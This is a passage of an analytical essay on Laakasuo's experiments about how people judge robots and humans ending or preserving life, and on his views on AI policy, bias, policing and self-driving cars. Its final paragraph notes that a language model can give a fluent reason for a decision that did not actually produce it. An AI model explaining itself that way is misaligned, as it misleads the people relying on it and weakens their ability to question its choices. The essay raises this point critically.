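| | Keep on | Not significant |
| Comatose patient, Study 1b | Switch off | 0.52 |
| | Keep on | Not significant |
| Patient asks to die, Study 4 | Withdraw the respirator | 0.29, not significant |
| | Each of the other three treatments | More than 0.44 |
| Comatose patient, competent doctors, Study 5 | Switch off | 0.15, not significant |
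| | Keep on | 0.47 |

Withdrawing the respirator is the closest match to Andy's case, so the researchers suggest that a conscious patient's request removes the effect. But the confidence interval for the gap in that treatment runs from −0.11 to 0.70, which includes a gap as large as the average for all four treatments. The gap was significant for the other three treatments and not for this one, but that doesn't show that this one is different, and the test of whether the gap depended on the treatment was not significant.

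Andy's story and the dying man's also differ in much more than consent, including the illness, the prognosis and the suffering. Because the two stories were in separate experiments, random assignment can't isolate the effect of the patient's request. Study 4 does show that people still approved less of a robot than of a human even when it did what the patient asked, so violated autonomy can't be the whole explanation.

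### A broader penalty than the theory allows

The results of Study 4 look more like a general penalty on machines than an asymmetry, but all four of its treatments ended in death, so it can't show what would have happened if the robot had refused. Study 5 included both decisions. The robot had a clear overall disadvantage (p < 0.001), and the decision made no significant difference to it (p = 0.57). Based on the test statistics, the gap between error-prone human and robot doctors was roughly 0.5 points for switching off and 0.3 for keeping on. The size of the gap did depend on the combination of competence and decision (p = 0.018), so the penalty wasn't quite uniform.

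The researchers also pooled all the studies except Study 6, measuring approval in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings were spread. When only humans took part, approval was 0.24 above average for ending the patient's life and 0.06 below average for keeping the patient alive. With any AI involvement, approval was 0.08 below average for ending the patient's life and 0.08 above average for keeping the patient alive. These figures suggest a full asymmetry, in which people approve less of machines than of humans ending a life, but slightly more of machines preserving one.

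A second analysis of the same data, which adjusted for the patient's consciousness and for who had supervised the decision, found a different pattern. Approval was 0.18 standard deviations lower when the decider was a robot, and a further 0.14 lower if the robot ended the patient's life. On the usual interpretation of such a model, the first figure is the penalty for a robot that keeps life support on. People would then approve less of a robot whichever decision it made, and the penalty would nearly double when it ended the patient's life. This combination fits the individual studies better than either effect alone, but it doesn't explain why the general penalty was missing from Studies 1a and 1b.

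Laakasuo and colleagues call the studies exploratory. None of their preregistered hypotheses held consistently, so they gave up formal hypothesis testing. They also present the studies in a different order from how they ran them. The large gap for switching off in Study 1a is still convincing, because it reappeared in several samples and three languages. The explanations are much less convincing, because the researchers chose among them after seeing the results.

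A better test of autonomy would keep Andy's case but add a living will. Some participants would read that he had asked doctors to switch off his life support in this situation, and others that he had asked them to keep it on. If people object to machines overriding patients, the robot should lose approval whenever it goes against his instructions. If they object to machines ending lives, it should lose approval for switching off his life support even when he had asked for it.

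## What Laakasuo infers for the use and regulation of AI

Laakasuo has argued both for accepting people's moral objections to AI as limits on its use and for trying to correct them. He says that lawmakers and care providers need to know what people will accept, but also that people's intuitions about AI are often wrong and distort democratic debate about it. For example, if a hospital learns that its patients think it wrong for a machine to switch off life support, it could accept this as a limit on what it may automate or try to clear it up as a misunderstanding.

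### Intuitions as a guide to policy

Since at least 2018, Laakasuo has argued that findings like his matter to legislators and to the officials who buy care robots. In his view, the more moral decisions a society automates, the more say its people should have in the rules the machines follow. In 2025, Laakasuo and colleagues made a similar case for medicine, arguing that researchers can't learn from ethical theory how the public would like hospitals to use a new technology, so they have to ask the communities it will affect. Asking is especially important when the motive for automating is partly financial. The developers of one program that predicts which patients will die recommend it as a way to save hospital resources and mention euthanasia decisions among its uses.

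However, what people will accept is hard to turn into a rule. The 2025 paper points out that people seem to want a medical robot to be competent but dislike it when it is coldly rational. In a study the paper cites, 30 physicians wanted AI to do mostly administrative work and humans to make the final decisions. But the life-support experiments suggest that this arrangement wouldn't fully satisfy the public, since approval dropped even when a human doctor made the final decision on an AI's recommendation.

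Public approval can also depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as appearance. In the University of Helsinki's *The appearance of robots affects our perception*, Laakasuo said that his research could inform regulation and product branding. He wondered whether people would judge a traffic violation by a stylish self-driving car differently from one by a less classy model. If they do, a manufacturer could win approval by making a car more stylish without making it safer.

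### Intuitions as an error

Laakasuo, Visala and Palomäki described about 13 features of human thinking that hinder discussion of AI's risks and ethics in their 2020 Finnish article *Kuinka ihmismieli vääristää keskustelua tekoälyn riskeistä ja etiikasta* ("How the human mind distorts the discussion of AI's risks and ethics"). The group's 2021 review makes much the same argument in English and adds a section on wishful thinking. In Laakasuo's experiments, people mostly judge machines more harshly than humans, but several of the features described in the 2020 article make people too trusting.

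The main example is a 2017 United Airlines flight. As Laakasuo and colleagues tell it, the flight was overbooked, nobody volunteered to leave, and an algorithm selected who had to go. No member of staff questioned the choice, and one passenger suffered a concussion and lost a tooth while being removed. Laakasuo's group suspects that the staff saw the algorithm as perfectly rational and so treated its choice as binding. Someone could have offered another passenger several thousand dollars instead of the original $800, but the algorithm wasn't able to factor that in and the staff didn't try it.

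The story doesn't show that people trust algorithms too much, because the group has no evidence of what the staff thought about the algorithm. The group concedes that a rigid company hierarchy might have been to blame. The staff might have done the same with a printed list of names from head office.

The group's warning about the phrase "they only do what they have been programmed to do" has better support. People who believe this may see little need to test a program once its code is correct, even though its behaviour also depends on its surroundings. Trading algorithms usually work reliably in a market full of humans, but several that haven't been tested together can set off feedback loops when they trade in the same market. Laakasuo and colleagues count at least three temporary crashes of this kind. They also describe image-recognition programs that label a picture of a dog as an ostrich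 after someone adds noise invisible to humans.

Wishful thinking adds to the problem. People tend to see a technology as all good or all bad, so when they hear about its benefits they play down its risks, even though large benefits and large risks often go together. The 2021 review compares hopes for a utopian AI to Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. By the same reasoning, any sacrifice would be worth making for a small chance of utopia. Such hopes can also discourage people from acting, for example on climate change if they expect future technology to solve it.

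### Telling a bias from a value

Laakasuo's two positions are compatible up to a point, because a government can find out what people think without doing what they want. The 2025 paper asks in one sentence which ethical boundaries society should guard and which cognitive biases it should be aware of, but it doesn't explain how to tell the boundaries from the biases.

In an essay for the Kone Foundation, Laakasuo wrote that emotions work in unexpected ways in completely new situations, and that people might do better to be more self-aware than to follow their unexamined instincts. But he doesn't want people to discard their sense of fairness or their dislike of cruelty, which are also older than computers. The fact that an intuition evolved before AI is a reason to examine it, but not proof that it is wrong.

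A more useful test is whether the intuition depends on a false belief about the machine. Someone who trusts an algorithm because they think it never makes mistakes should change their mind when they learn its error rate. But a person who objects to a robot forcing medicine on a patient may know exactly how the robot works, so education may have no mistake to correct. In the life-support experiments, explaining how the AI reached its decisions hardly raised approval, which is slight evidence that disapproval often doesn't depend on a false belief. The explanations were brief, though, and a longer course might do more.

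### Robots that people care about

Laakasuo thinks people are making a mistake about care robots, but he wants to keep part of it. Designers give these robots large eyes and helpless faces so that people will feel protective towards them. Laakasuo and colleagues worry that this deceives people, especially those with dementia, and that it could lead others to treat old people like small children with toys. They accept that sharing feelings can improve wellbeing, but say nobody knows the long-term effects of comfort based on an illusion.

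They nevertheless see merit in teaching people to approach robots as moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally, while acknowledging that robots probably aren't. In the Finnish article, they even suggest that society could require some kind of respectful treatment of robots. Their reason is that cruelty to lifelike robots might make people more callous towards each other, as some philosophers, following Kant, have argued that cruelty to animals does.

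The evidence for this is thin. The review cites a finding that slaughterhouse workers have lower wellbeing than people in other unpleasant jobs, but that finding involves real animals and measures how the workers feel, not how they treat others. Violent computer games would be a closer comparison, but the review mentions only that killing game characters doesn't usually upset people as robot "abuse" does. The proposal also conflicts with the group's main advice, because people who practise treating robots as though they had feelings may find it harder to remember that the robots probably have none.

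Laakasuo was more sceptical about machines looking after children. In *Dr. Laakasuo of Cognitive Science*, a student magazine interview on 18 November 2017, Shevchenko asked him which professions would disappear. He said that replacing day care teachers would be a political decision based on values, and a horrible idea at the time, because he didn't expect even remotely reliable machines for the job within 30 to 40 years. He expected AI to take over doctors' paperwork but not to replace them. His forecast about day care looks much less likely to hold now than it did in 2017. His point about values doesn't depend on that forecast, since parents could still object to a perfectly reliable machine.

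### Policing and other people's crimes

In policing, Laakasuo worries that the public will accept too much. Laakasuo and colleagues say that companies often market surveillance technology by appealing to safety, usually from other people. They use the film *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, to introduce the problem of false positives, the innocent people whom a system flags.

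Some invented numbers show how large this problem can be. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of one million are going to commit a serious crime, and that a program correctly classifies 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. It would flag 990 of the future criminals, but also 9,990 of the other 999,000 people, so about 91% of those flagged would be innocent. A politician could truthfully call the program 99% accurate, and many voters would probably assume that nearly everyone it flags is guilty.

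Predictions can also create the evidence that seems to confirm them. If a program sends more police to a neighbourhood because officers have found cannabis there, they will find more and make new arrests. The review mentions courts only in passing, noting that profiling evidence has been considered unfair at trial because it holds defendants responsible for other people's crimes.

The group attributes much of the support for profiling to a bias towards "us" over "them". People favour harsh measures against crimes they associate with outsiders, and they rarely imagine themselves as the target. Financial crime does more damage overall than drug crime, according to the review, but it doesn't feel like a threat to safety. The Finnish article by Laakasuo and colleagues describes an algorithm that searched one EU country's tax records for evaders until eurozone finance ministers and the country's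 creditors blocked the investigation. The group doubts that the ministers and creditors would have intervened if the targets had been local drug users. The article's account of the case comes from Yanis Varoufakis, who was Greece's finance minister and a party to the dispute, so it gives only one side.

The bias towards insiders doesn't depend on misunderstanding AI. Someone could know exactly how a profiling program works and still want the police to use it only on immigrants. Lessons on machine learning wouldn't change that preference, but a law that applies the same limits to everyone would at least restrict how the police could act on it.

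### Whether outcomes should decide

Many supporters of automation would say that neither intuition nor its correction matters much. In their view, society should use self-driving cars if they kill fewer people than human drivers do, and public unease is just one more downside to weigh. This is a form of consequentialism, the theory that only consequences make an act right or wrong. Laakasuo's group uses the term "vulgar" consequentialism for the crude version, which is based on short-term benefits and ignores rights and dignity.

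Laakasuo and colleagues object that the benefits of self-driving cars are hard to estimate and that designers have to choose in advance who is expendable in a crash. They expect manufacturers to protect passengers over pedestrians, because people wouldn't buy cars that didn't, and who lives would then depend on who could afford the car. They also cite surveys in which people wanted self-driving cars to save as many lives as possible, even by sacrificing passengers, but preferred not to ride in such cars themselves.

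Someone who counts every life equally would also condemn a car that kills two pedestrians to save its owner, so the complaint about protecting the buyer isn't really an objection to consequentialism. The fault lies with the market, and regulators could correct it by setting the same rule for every manufacturer. The group also uses the familiar case of killing one person so that their organs can save ten others, which counts against simple consequentialism only if people can trust their intuition that the killing is wrong. Here Laakasuo relies on moral intuition as evidence, though elsewhere he warns that it misleads people about AI. He could reply that moral intuition evolved to judge cases like this one, which involve only humans.

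His strongest objection is that companies test self-driving cars on public roads without the consent of the people nearby, who become unpaid test subjects. No university ethics board would approve an experiment like that. But pedestrians never agreed to share the road with learner drivers either, and if the cars are safer, delaying them also leads to deaths. Consent alone can't settle whether to allow the tests, so much depends on who is held responsible for deaths the cars cause.

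People usually know whom to punish when a human driver causes a fatal crash, but when a self-driving car causes one, responsibility is spread among the programmers, the manufacturer and society. Laakasuo and colleagues expect the company to face only a fine for negligence, which would leave the victim's family with a lasting sense of injustice and make deaths a business expense. In the University of Helsinki's *How do you punish a robot?*, Laakasuo asked whether people would punish a machine by kicking it to pieces. People can want somebody to answer for the death without making the mistake of wanting to punish the car. A law that made manufacturers liable could meet that demand without requiring anyone to decide whether a car is a moral agent.

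The group also argues that devices make killing seem less serious. People find it more acceptable to kill one person to save another by pressing a button than by strangling them. The review calls this the doctrine of double effect, but that doctrine normally holds that it can be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when causing the same harm intentionally would be wrong. Someone who presses a button to kill a person intends the death as much as a strangler does. The Finnish article's term, *välinesokeus* (roughly "tool blindness"), fits better. But it doesn't explain why, as Bonnefon and colleagues report, people judge a crash more severely when a self-driving car causes it. Perhaps they judge the crash itself harshly but are lenient towards the people responsible for the car.

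### Education, testing and law

Laakasuo and colleagues put much of their hope in education, and want schools to teach how AI works so that people can learn to regulate their intuitive reactions and eventually develop a cultural category for machines. In the 2025 paper, they add that people think they understand a human doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, and that teaching them about algorithms might make them more accepting. But greater acceptance isn't the same as better judgment, and it would make matters worse for someone who already trusts a program too much.

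The 2021 review recommends education, but it also reports that even scientifically minded people keep their biases about risks and benefits after learning more about a subject. Education may work better on factual errors, such as the belief that programmers can always predict what a program will do, than on wishful thinking or hostility to outsiders.

Laakasuo's group wants institutions and the law to pay more attention to how algorithms behave in different environments. Such testing doesn't require people to think differently, and the group's trading example implies that the tests should include other algorithms. The group admits that a program can pass every test and still fail in a new situation. It also thinks people should always be free to question an algorithm's recommendation, which would have helped on the United flight if the staff had felt able to do so. The group does not say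 who should run the tests or what result should keep a product off the market.

Otherwise, the group relies on the rule of law and on democratic agreement about rights and duties. It says that each person has an absolute value that nobody can convert into money or utility. Taken literally, this would rule out ordinary road traffic, since setting any speed limit above walking pace means accepting some deaths in return for convenience. It makes more sense as a limit on companies that would rather pay for accidents than prevent them.

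### From imagined robots to language models

In Laakasuo's experiments, people answered questions about imagined machines, often in stories set decades in the future. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge the usual limits of such studies, including convenience samples and lack of realism. Since then, language models have made AI part of many people's everyday lives, and they differ from the robots in the stories in ways that could matter.

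The 2025 paper suggests that a robot's human-like body, real or imagined, may be part of what lowers approval. If so, people might judge chatbots less harshly, since most have no body. Chatbots can also give reasons and answer a family's questions about their relative, which the AI in the experiment on explanations did not do. But the ratings of ChatGPT that Ladak and colleagues collected suggest that conversation has not convinced people that these systems have feelings. If people object to AI decision-makers because they lack a mind, good answers may not help much.

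To find out, researchers could let participants question a doctor about Andy's life support, telling half of them that the doctor is human and half that it is a language model. If everyone got the same answers, any remaining gap in approval couldn't come from the quality of the reasons.

Language models also change the argument about excessive trust. In 2021 the group thought it extremely unlikely that AI could account for all the unspoken knowledge people use in a situation like the one on the United flight. A current model could easily suggest offering the passengers more money. But it can also give a convincing reason for a bad decision, and that reason may not be what produced the decision. The airline's staff had only a list of names to defer to. Someone who asks a language model why it chose a passenger will get a fluent answer, and may find it even harder to disagree.
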